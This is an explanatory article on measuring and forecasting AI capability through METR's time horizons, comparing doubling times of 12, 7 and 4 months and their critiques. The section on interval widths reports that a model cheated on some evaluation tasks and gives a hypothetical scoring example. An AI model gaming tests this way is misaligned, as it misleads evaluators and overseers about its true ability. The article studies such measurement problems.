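# AI capability doubling every 12, 7 or 4 months: the evidence for a plateau and for acceleration

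## What does it mean to say that AI capability doubles?

AI models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude are programs that developers train on very large amounts of text and other data. They can answer questions, write code and operate other software. Many forecasts of what they will do next rest on an assumption about how long their capability takes to double. Someone who expects progress to slow might assume 12 months. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, measured about 7 months for the period from 2019 to 2025, and the trend since 2024 looks closer to 4.

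A doubling time requires a quantity that can double, and most measurements of AI do not provide one. AI is usually measured with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which a model's score is the share it gets right. A model that solves 60% of the tasks cannot double its score. In the AXRP interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR researcher David Rein says that models typically do badly on a new benchmark, then developers improve them until they reach 100%, or as near to it as mistakes in the test allow. *Interpreting ECI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, puts the usual time to this point, called saturation, at one to three years. Because each benchmark lasts only a few years, comparing a model from 2019 with one from 2026 means comparing scores on two different tests, and someone has to judge by eye how much harder the second test is.

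### Measuring in human time

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can solve, rather than the share it solves. A task's length is the time a skilled human needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Task length has no upper limit, so a time horizon can double any number of times.

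The procedure begins with a set of tasks, and METR's first set had 170, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person three seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run about thirty times faster takes eight hours.

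METR then paid professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks and timed them. They made over 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow worker affects less than the ordinary average. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. The researchers had no human timings for 21 tasks, so they estimated those lengths themselves. The share of tasks with estimated lengths has since grown. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that experts estimated the lengths of 29% of the 228 tasks METR adopted in January 2026.

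Next, the model attempts each task about eight times, using software that lets it run commands and see the results. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure. For tasks with graded scores, METR sets the pass mark at human performance.

The last step is to fit a curve through the results. Kwa and colleagues use a logistic curve, an S-shape that falls from near 100% on very short tasks to near 0% on very long ones:

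p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ T)))

Here p is the chance of success, T is the time a human takes to do the task, and h and β are the two numbers that make the formula fit the results best. β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When T equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon.

Suppose a model produced these results (the success rates are invented):

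| Human time for the task | Success rate | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 7½ minutes | 90% | 91% |
| 30 minutes | 70% | 68% |
| 2 hours | 30% | 32% |
| 8 hours | 10% | 9% |

The best fit has a β of about 0.76 and crosses 50% at one hour, although no task in the set takes an hour. The same curve crosses 80% at about 17 minutes, which is the model's 80% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found similar gaps, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, though the two grew at nearly the same pace.

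The invented model averages 50% across the four task lengths. If its successors had horizons of 4, 16 and 64 hours, with the same steepness, they would average about 72%, 89% and 97% on the same tasks. An ordinary benchmark would show smaller and smaller gains, even though the horizon quadrupled each time.

The example also shows the method's weakness. For the last of those models, the 50% point lies at 64 hours, eight times the length of the longest task, and its position depends almost wholly on the assumed shape of the curve. METR therefore needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it solves, as Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. METR has had to extend its original task set of March 2025, now called TH1, twice, with TH1.1 in January 2026 and TH2 in November 2026. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable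 Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that TH2 adds tasks that would take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones.

### What a two-hour horizon means

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI system works unattended. On tasks they complete, AI systems usually finish several times faster than people do. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair uncovers a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the previous ones.

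"Half the time" is an average across tasks of similar length, and success on individual tasks can vary widely. GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours, always solved about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The comparison is with a competent human newcomer, such as a freelancer on the first day. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on repairs to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, so a task that takes a contractor two hours may take a maintainer ten minutes.

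Task length is also an odd measure of difficulty. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein, objected that multiplying 67 by 34 and solving a simple differential equation each take a few minutes for people who know how, yet the second seems harder. Rein replied that METR wants to factor out such expertise. Models already answer questions that few humans can, but still fail at mundane tasks with many steps. He suggested that human time may be closer to a measure of how many actions a task requires, though he called this an open question. People also disagree about whether going from three-minute to six-minute tasks is as large a gain in ability as going from three-hour to six-hour tasks.

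### The doubling formula

With a horizon for each model, METR plots the horizons against the dates on which developers announced the models. The dates play no part in calculating the horizons, so nothing in the method forces the points into a line. If they do fall into one, a single number describes the growth. Let H₀ be the horizon at the start and d the doubling time. After a time t the horizon is

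H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

A horizon of one hour that doubles every six months becomes two hours after six months, four after twelve and sixteen after twenty-four. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log₂ H(t) = log₂ H₀ + t/d

which is the equation of a straight line with slope 1/d. A logarithmic chart, on which each step up the vertical axis multiplies the value by the same factor, therefore shows a constant doubling time as a straight line. The line also explains why d can be more trustworthy than any single horizon. If METR had overestimated every human time by a factor of three, every point would sit too high by the same distance and the slope would not change.

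On an ordinary chart the same growth looks like a curve that gets ever steeper, and people sometimes call that acceleration. In what follows the word means something stricter: d itself gets shorter, and the line on the logarithmic chart bends upwards. When d gets longer, the line bends towards the horizontal. Here are three invented histories, all starting from a horizon of one hour, with the month in which each reaches a given length:

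| Horizon | d grows (4, 6, 8, 10 months) | d constant (6 months) | d shrinks (8, 6, 4, 2 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | month 4 | month 6 | month 8 |
| 4 hours | month 10 | month 12 | month 14 |
| 8 hours | month 18 | month 18 | month 18 |
| 16 hours | month 28 | month 24 | month 20 |

At month 18 all three have reached eight hours, and the first and latest values alone give an average doubling time of six months for each. Yet the next doubling takes ten months in one case, six in another and two in the third. Such a change in the doubling time is hard to detect early. METR declines to fit a curve that levels off, arguing that the first part of such a curve looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

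### A score that rises in points

Epoch AI deals with saturation in another way, by combining many benchmarks (41 in mid-2026) into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It describes this as stitching the benchmarks together, using models that were tested on more than one. For example, if a model scores 90% on an old benchmark and 20% on a new one, the new one is harder. A later model that scores 70% on the new benchmark then ranks above the first, even if nobody tested it on the old one.

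The ECI scale has no maximum. Epoch AI set it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. In theory, a ten-point gain is the same improvement anywhere on the scale. But the zero is arbitrary, as it is on the Celsius scale, so a score of 150 does not mean a model is twice as capable as one that scores 75, and the ECI has no doubling time. Steady progress on it means a constant number of points a year, and acceleration means more points a year than before.

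Epoch AI noted that, when the index launched, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon. At that ratio, a gain of ten points in a year would match a doubling time of six months. The ratio was observed in past models and may change. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the ECI can combine many benchmarks because it doesn't use an outside unit such as human time, but this also makes its numbers harder to interpret than METR's.

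### What goes in

The horizon and the ECI both measure outputs of AI development. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) distinguishes outputs from inputs such as computing power, data, human labour and now AI coding agents. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Suppose a developer uses four times as much compute as a year earlier, and better methods reach any given level of performance with a quarter of the operations. The new model is then about as good as one trained with last year's methods and sixteen times last year's compute, so effective compute has grown sixteenfold, or doubled four times.

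Developers turn these inputs into capability in several ways.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust the billions of numbers inside a model until it predicts the next fragment of text well across a huge collection of writing. Most of the model's general knowledge comes from this stage, and for years developers raised capability mainly by scaling up pretraining.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training makes it more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that scored well. Newsroom America reports that the method has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm.

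Reasoning models, which arrived in 2024, work through a problem in many written steps before they answer, so they use more computing power on each question. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) points out that their effects are hard to separate from those of heavier reinforcement learning, which arrived over the same few months.

### Why a line might bend down

A paradigm is a way of producing capability, such as pretraining on text or reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. From here on, "plateau" means a lasting fall in the rate of progress because the current paradigm yields less. Other causes can bend the trend line in exactly the same way, and simple arithmetic shows why people confuse them with a plateau.

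Suppose the developer whose effective compute doubles four times a year gets half a doubling of the time horizon from each of those doublings. The horizon then doubles twice a year, so d is six months. If the paradigm plateaus and each doubling of effective compute produces only a quarter of a doubling of the horizon, d rises to 12 months. But d also rises to 12 months if the yield stays the same and effective compute doubles only twice a year, because chips, electricity, money or data have run short. METR's chart would show the same bend in both cases, so one has to look at the inputs to tell them apart.

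The forum post *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR's January 2026 update, forecasts slower progress in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on compute. A developer can multiply a small share many times over at modest cost, but a large share can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. Progress could therefore slow even if reinforcement learning still works as well per unit of compute as it ever did.

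In a deliberate pause, developers or governments halt training or hold back a finished model even though the paradigm is still productive and chips are available. METR publishes time horizons for public models and plots them by announcement date, so an unreleased model does not appear on the chart. The public line goes flat, though capability inside the company may be higher than the last point shows, and the line can jump when the model is released.

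## Where do the figures of 12, 7 and 4 months come from, and how far apart do they lead?

The 7-month and 4-month doubling times come from lines fitted to different sets of models on METR's chart. The 12-month figure is an assumption about what a slowdown might look like.

### Seven months

METR published the seven-month figure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The newest model in the first version of the study was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. The revised version adds OpenAI's o3, at 110 minutes. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is at the other end of the chart, at two seconds. Going from two seconds to 110 minutes takes almost twelve doublings, or about one every six months over roughly six years.

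An estimate from only two endpoints is unreliable, so Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons of 12 frontier models, the most capable of their day. The fitted horizon doubles every 207 days, or 6.8 months. They then drew random samples from their tasks and attempts 10,000 times, refitting the line each time, which gave a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days, or 5.5 to 7.9 months. The horizon grows 4.6 times a year at the short end of that interval and 2.9 times at the long end.

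The result held up under some simple checks. When Kwa and colleagues left out the 66 shortest tasks, none longer than 30 seconds, and looked only at models from 2023 on, the horizon grew about 20% faster than over the whole period. They counted this as agreement. METR also tried fitting growth by a constant amount each year and a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date, but both fitted the data much worse than an exponential.

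Kwa and colleagues then extended the trend line to 167 hours, a month of human work. They chose a month partly because new employees begin to generate economic value after about that long, so an AI system with a one-month horizon might be able to learn the background knowledge of a job as a new hire does. Their central estimate for reaching that horizon was mid-2029. The study's conclusion gives an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030. The introduction puts the late end at mid-2031, but only mid-2030 matches the width of about two years stated elsewhere in the study.

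To test how much the date could move, they resampled the tasks, attempts and models, varied the settings of the statistical fit, and multiplied every human time by a random factor drawn from the spread of real timings. They again ran each test 10,000 times, and a doubling time much longer than eight months remained unlikely in every test.

Kwa and colleagues found it improbable that the horizon was doubling as slowly as once a year between 2019 and 2025. This is not evidence against a future slowdown, because the exercise tests only how precisely the data determine the past trend. It leaves out any later change in the trend and any difference between METR's tasks and real work, the two factors to which Kwa and colleagues attribute most of their uncertainty.

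Many readers also took the forecast as confirmation that AGI, meaning AI that could replace most workers or at least most remote workers, would arrive within five years. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* objects that the study has little bearing on AGI, except as evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. Kwa and colleagues themselves distinguish a one-month horizon on software tasks from "1-month AGI", a system that outperforms most knowledgeable people on work they are given a month to do.

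### Four months

The same study gives reasons to doubt the seven-month figure. o3 lay well above the long-run trend line, and a gap that large would have had a probability of about 0.6% if the old trend had still held. When Kwa and colleagues used only models from 2024, the doubling time on METR's tasks was 143 days, or 4.7 months.

A second test by Kwa and colleagues gave an even shorter doubling time, around 70 days, but it is weaker evidence. It applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to public software projects. The benchmark's task lengths are estimates for an engineer who has spent a few hours with the code. For the easiest tasks, these estimates fall especially far below the times METR's contractors needed. Weaker models solve mostly easy tasks, so their horizons come out too short and the trend from them to newer models looks too steep.

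METR presented the four-month figure tentatively. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) still described the horizon as doubling every seven months, "possibly accelerating to every 4 months in 2024". Kwa and colleagues had low confidence in the recent trend because it included only seven frontier models.

They nevertheless compare the two rates. At the long-run rate, AI can do tasks that take a person a working month by around mid-2029. At the 2024–2025 rate, half the probability for that milestone falls in 2027 or even late 2026. The choice of models therefore moves the date by about two years. Adding the mid-2025 models hardly changes this gap. The recent rate then gives a date at the end of 2027, and the long-run rate gives one at the end of 2029.

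Writers now usually describe METR's trend as a doubling every four months. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, even attributes the four-month doubling time to METR's original chart, whose headline figure was seven months. He also reports one of roughly 3.6 months from METR's November 2026 update.

### Twelve months

None of these fits gives a doubling time close to 12 months, and no published set of scenarios seems to use 12, 7 and 4 months together. The 12-month figure is a round number that represents a marked slowdown. At 365 days, it is far above the upper end of the interval for 2019 to 2025, which is 240 days, so it makes sense only as a claim that the trend will change.

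A slowdown to a 12-month doubling time would cut the pace of progress by about 40% if the current doubling time is seven months, and by two thirds if it is four. Progress could slow even more than that. A severe plateau could stretch the doubling time to several years, and the horizon might stop doubling altogether.

### From a working week to a working year

A projection needs a starting value as well as a rate. The latest starting value comes from METR's report of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). According to Faisal, who cites the news site The Information, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The calculations below take that as a 50% horizon of 40 hours.

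*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) cites an estimate of similar length, 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful available models, from Benjamin Todd, founder of the AI safety organisation 80,000 Hours. Todd based it on Anthropic's AECI, an internal capability index, rather than on new attempts at timed tasks, so it makes 40 hours plausible but is not an independent measurement.

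Solving the doubling formula for time gives

t = d × log₂(H / H₀)

where H is the horizon one is waiting for and H₀ today's. A working month of 167 hours is 4.2 times as long as a working week, which makes 2.06 doublings. A working year of 2,000 hours is 50 times as long, or 5.64 doublings. Multiplying by the three doubling times and counting from November 2026 produces these dates:

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon of a working month | Horizon of a working year |
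|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 times | 25 months, December 2028 | 68 months, July 2032 |
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 14 months, January 2028 | 40 months, March 2030 |
| 4 months | 8 times | 8 months, July 2027 | 23 months, October 2028 |

The slow and fast forecasts reach a horizon of one working month less than a year and a half apart, and a horizon of one working year almost four years apart. By November 2029, the horizon would be 320 hours with a 12-month doubling time, about 1,400 hours with a seven-month doubling time, and about 20,000 hours, or ten years of one person's work, with a four-month doubling time. Nobody has timed people on tasks that long, and it isn't clear what such a task would be, so METR would soon be unable to check the fast forecast.

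The seven-month row gives January 2028, while Kwa and colleagues used the same rate and arrived at mid-2029. The dates differ because the row starts from a higher value. On their trend line, the frontier would not have reached 40 hours until the spring of 2028. Anyone who assumes a seven-month doubling time from now on therefore accepts that the horizon got well ahead of the old trend, and assumes that it will grow at the old rate from there.

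The three rates lead to clearly different time horizons within a year. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its 50% horizon as 4 hours and 49 minutes. From there, a 12-month doubling time would lead to about 10 hours by November 2026, a seven-month one to 16 and a four-month one to 39. Cotra (2026) similarly calculated in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the long-run rate implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. The reported horizon of a working week is close to what the four-month rate predicts. But METR changed its task set twice in between, and those changes could account for some of the apparent growth.

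The 12-month row also assumes that the slowdown begins at once. If the horizon instead grew at the four-month rate for one more year and then slowed to one doubling a year, it would pass a working month in July 2027, as in the fast forecast, and reach a working year in July 2030, two years earlier than in the table. A slowdown forecast therefore depends on when the slowdown starts as well as how much growth slows.

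### If the starting value is wrong

Suppose that the true horizon today is a quarter of the assumed one. The frontier then has two more doublings to go, whatever the target. That delays every date by 24 months if the doubling time is 12 months, by 14 months if it is seven, and by 8 months if it is four. If the true horizon is four times the assumed one, the dates come forward by the same amounts. For a working year, this gives:

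| True horizon in November 2026 | 12-month doubling | 7-month doubling | 4-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | July 2034 | May 2031 | June 2029 |
| 40 hours | July 2032 | March 2030 | October 2028 |
| 160 hours | July 2030 | January 2029 | February 2028 |

Errors of this size are realistic. When METR (2026) announced TH1.1, it noted that the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 had been 4.4 times the estimate on the old task set. On the new set it was still 2.3 times the estimate, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more. For the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra reports an estimate of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and she does not take the 12 literally. The November figure uses new tasks, but Faisal reports that most of their human times are also estimates.

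For a near target, such an error can matter more than the disagreement over the rate. The four-month and seven-month forecasts reach a working month about six months apart, but a starting value that is off by a factor of four moves the date by 8 months in the first forecast and 14 in the second. For a working year, the rate matters more, because the two forecasts are 17 months apart and the same error still moves the dates by 8 and 14 months.

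The right starting value also depends on whose working time is counted. On METR's own software, contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If that ratio always held, 40 hours of a newcomer's work would take someone who knows the project 2 to 8 hours. A forecast in the expert's hours would then come out 9 to 17 months later if capability doubles every four months, and 28 to 50 months later if it doubles every 12 months. The ratio comes from a small set of repairs, so it shows only how large the correction could be.

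Naam argues for an even larger correction. He compared 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with what OpenAI and Google published about AI systems working on real tasks inside the two companies. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which delays the forecast based on four-month doublings by about 20 months and the one based on 12-month doublings by five years. This calculation assumes that the ratio stays constant. Naam finds that it is growing, which would mean that horizons on real work are growing more slowly than those on METR's chart.

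### If half the time isn't good enough

Requiring success on 80% of tasks instead of 50% has the same effect as lowering the starting value, because the 80% horizon is shorter and has further to grow. If both horizons double at the same rate, the 80% horizon stays the same number of doublings behind, and the delay is that number multiplied by the doubling time.

A fivefold gap, in the middle of the range that Kwa and colleagues found, equals 2.3 doublings. These take 9 months at the four-month rate, 16 at the seven-month rate and 28 at the 12-month rate. For tasks that take a working month, the stricter standard therefore widens the difference between the slowest and fastest forecasts from about a year and a half to about three years.

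The gap isn't always fivefold. The Decoder reports an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, about the same as for older models, although its 50% horizon was the longest measured at the time. The 50% horizon was almost eleven times as long, a gap of 3.4 doublings, which increases the delay to 14 months at the four-month rate and 41 months at the 12-month rate. If the 80% horizon kept growing more slowly than the 50% horizon in new models, its doubling time would be longer and the delay would keep increasing. One model is weak evidence for that, and METR still describes the two trends as very similar.

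## Which doubling time do METR's measurements support, and how firm is it?

METR's recent measurements support a doubling time of about four months, perhaps a little less. Over the whole period since 2019, the doubling time is still seven months. The method's known faults mostly make individual horizons too long or too short and hardly change the doubling time. The newest part of the trend is less certain because it depends on long tasks for which METR has few human timings.

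### From TH1.1 to TH2

When METR moved from TH1 to TH1.1 in January 2026, it calculated three doubling times, depending on how far back the models go:

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days (6.4 months) | 3.6 times |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days (4.3 months) | 6.9 times |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days (2.9 months) | 17 times |

The first row mixes two task sets because METR did not re-estimate any model from before 2023 on the new tasks and kept the old TH1 values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The resulting doubling time is 5% shorter than the 207 days Kwa and colleagues found, so the new tasks barely changed the long-run trend.

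The recent trend changed much more. For models from 2024 on, Kwa and colleagues had found a doubling time of 143 days, which has since dropped to 89. Newer models account for some of the drop, but the choice of tasks can also affect the result, and METR notes that the trend is somewhat sensitive to it. The usually quoted doubling time of four months lies between the second and third rows.

A correction in March 2026 then lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. A two-year trend line with a doubling time of 89 days contains about eight doublings, so losing a third of one at the end lengthens the doubling time only to about 93 days.

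TH1.1 soon had too few hard tasks. METR tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from the newsletter Faster, Please!, places the result at the upper edge of what the tasks could measure, roughly 16 hours. METR cautioned that measurements at that level are noisy.

TH2, which has longer tasks, followed in November. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, writes that some capabilities still grow exponentially on the new tasks, though models did worse on those that call for judgement. Faisal reports a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days. This corresponds to tenfold growth in a year and falls between the January fits for models from 2023 and from 2024. But Kinniment and colleagues warn in their title that capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

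### Testing the three rates backwards

The comparison that started from Claude Opus 4.5 covered only one year. Starting in early 2025 gives a longer test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes on TH1.1. Projecting from there gives these horizons, in hours:

| Model | 12-month doubling | 7-month doubling | 4-month doubling | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
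| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 8.0 | about 12 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, March 2026 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 9.5 | at least 16 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 2.9 | 6.1 | 24 | about 40 (TH2) |

Every measured value is above even the four-month forecast, although the March correction could lower the first to just below it. An increase from one hour to 40 hours in a little over 18 months is 5.3 doublings, or one every 3.4 months.

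The 40-hour figure, Faisal's "work week", is the least reliable number in the table because it comes from a different task set than the 60 minutes at the start. Changing the task set can considerably change the measured horizon of the same model. When METR replaced TH1 with TH1.1, its estimate rose by about a tenth for Claude Opus 4.5, by about a fifth for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by more than half for GPT-5, from a little over two hours to 3 hours 34 minutes.

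If TH2 inflated GPT-6 Astra's horizon by half, the comparable value would be about 27 hours, still slightly more than a four-month doubling predicts. The result would fit a seven-month doubling only if the new tasks exaggerated the horizon by a factor of 6.5, and a 12-month doubling only if they exaggerated it by a factor of 14. The previous change of tasks had no effect that large, which is reassuring but not conclusive, because TH2 is a bigger change. The other three rows point the same way, and they avoid the problem because both ends of the comparison come from TH1.1.

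The starting model makes only a small difference. The horizon doubled every 3.7 months from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra, or every 4.5 months starting from GPT-4, which was released in March 2023 and which Lee gives a horizon of 4 minutes. Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's original study, wrote in a note for METR on its limitations that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months after the study came out, which is one doubling every three and a half months.

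### How wide the intervals are

Each of these horizon estimates is very uncertain. On TH1, METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In his note for METR, Kwa says he has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5. Intervals used to extend about a factor of two in each direction but widened as models began to solve most of the tasks.

The horizon would have doubled every two months since Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the top of that interval, and every eight months at the bottom, which is slower than the long-run trend. In November 2025, the measurement of Claude Opus 4.5 alone was therefore too imprecise to distinguish a four-month doubling time from a seven-month one.

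METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was more informative, despite an interval from 5 to 66 hours. At 12 hours, it was twice the estimate for GPT-5.2, a model only two months older. Many people took this as a sign of acceleration, but METR's David Rein warned, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concluded in April 2026 that the apparent acceleration of the preceding months could be a statistical artefact.

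That caution was right about the jump between those two models. But even the lower bound of 5 hours is above the 3.3 hours that a seven-month doubling predicts, and it implies a doubling time of about five months. The starting value is also uncertain. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true horizon was two hours, a seven-month doubling gives 6.6 hours a year later, which is inside the interval. For that to be the explanation, the earlier horizon would have to be underestimated and the later one overestimated. Kwa also points out that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the individual horizons, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

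More attempts at the same tasks would not narrow the intervals by much, because later attempts mostly repeat the result of the first one or two. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the pairs of AI and task, the AI either solved the task in every attempt or failed it in every attempt. The figure would be about 60% if the attempts were independent and had the success rates that the fitted curves predict. Narrower intervals therefore require more long tasks, which are the most expensive kind to make and to time people on.

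Cheating also makes time horizons harder to estimate. METR's June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated, and METR did not consider its figures robust. For example, a hypothetical model might attempt ten tasks that take people eight hours, solving four honestly, cheating on two and failing four. Its success rate is 60% if METR counts cheating as success, 50% if it drops those attempts and 40% if it counts them as failures. The 50% horizon is then longer than eight hours, exactly eight hours or shorter than eight hours, respectively.

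### Errors in the human times

Critics have also attacked the human side of METR's comparison. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR tested a very small and biased sample of its own peers, and that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers.

Kwa concedes in METR's note that the choice of people matters, because top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the professionals METR hired. Using ordinary averages instead of geometric means would make the task times about 25% longer. METR also ignores failed human attempts, because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. If it treated a failure after six hours as evidence that the task takes more than six hours, the measured lengths would increase.

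*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), estimates how much such choices matter. METR treats the time humans need for each task as exactly known. Adding the uncertainty from few attempts, failed attempts and estimated times widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. Taking failed attempts into account also raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in these times as large as the typical difference between two people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

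The doubling time, by contrast, changed by less than 10% in every variation, which is less than two weeks for a doubling time of four months. ErnestScribbler says that AI wrote practically all the code, and one forum analysis is not strong evidence by itself. But the result agrees with METR's own tests of random errors in the human times, and an error shared by all the tasks doesn't change the slope. Witkin's complaint about the sample could be entirely correct without changing the doubling time.

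An error that grows with task length does change the slope of the trend line. Kwa replies that METR's tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, or 13 doublings. If METR had overestimated the length of the longest tasks by a factor of two relative to the shortest, one of those 13 doublings would not be real, and a measured doubling time of seven months would really be about seven and a half.

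This defence works for the long-run trend but much less well for the recent one, which covers only 5.3 doublings between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-6 Astra. If one of them is spurious, the doubling time rises from 3.4 months to 4.2. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with a version of this worry. Most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so a consistent error in their estimated lengths could lead METR to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025. TH2 probably makes the problem worse, because it has longer tasks and relies mainly on estimates. Still, the recent doubling time would be seven months only if METR had overestimated the lengths of the long tasks by a factor of 6.5 relative to the short ones.

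METR's estimate of the doubling time could also be too long. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which the public data cannot confirm or rule out. Those people would have finished sooner than a typical professional, making the long tasks look shorter than they are. The newest models would then have longer horizons than METR reports, and horizons would have grown faster. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

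### Where longer tasks aren't harder

METR's curve rests on the assumption that every doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at UC Berkeley, tested this in October 2026 on TH1.1's 228 tasks and 26 AIs, up to Claude Mythos Preview. They wrote the chance of success p as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ T)

where T is the human time for the task, α is the ability of the AI, and β sets how quickly success falls with difficulty. The function f converts human time into difficulty. In METR's version f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine its shape, requiring only that difficulty never falls as tasks get longer.

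METR had considered flexible curves. Kwa recommended them to anyone with a large enough benchmark, but thought METR had too few tasks to fit more than a couple of extra parameters. When METR tried a separate flexible curve for each AI, the predictions did not improve. Nguyen and Fithian use one curve for all the AIs, which needs far fewer parameters. In a second version, they also give each task its own difficulty, let related tasks resemble each other, and account for repeated attempts usually ending the same way.

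To compare the methods, they divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitted the curves to four groups and predicted the results on the fifth. Both of their versions predicted the results better than the straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest AIs, all the methods give nearly the same curve.

The fitted f is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is almost flat, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten. As an invented example, suppose difficulty rises by one unit per doubling on most of the scale, but by only one unit in total between 2 and 30 minutes. An AI with a 2-minute horizon would then need only one unit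 of extra ability to reach 30 minutes, which is almost four doublings.

This seems to cast doubt on the recent trend. By Lee's figures, GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes and o1 had one of 40 minutes in December 2024, so the most capable models crossed most of the flat stretch between those two releases. If METR's chart contained a jump there that took little improvement in ability, it could make growth since 2023 look too fast.

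METR's published horizons apparently don't contain the jump, because METR assumed a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the AIs' abilities, the α in the formula. Once rescaled to fit METR's chart, these almost coincided with the published horizons (R² = 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect match). METR's values for AIs in the flat stretch may therefore be wrong as horizons, but they are good measurements of ability on these tasks. If so, the steeper line since 2024 reflects faster growth in ability, not the odd shape of f. The backward test is even less likely to be affected by that shape, since it starts at 60 minutes, above the flat stretch.

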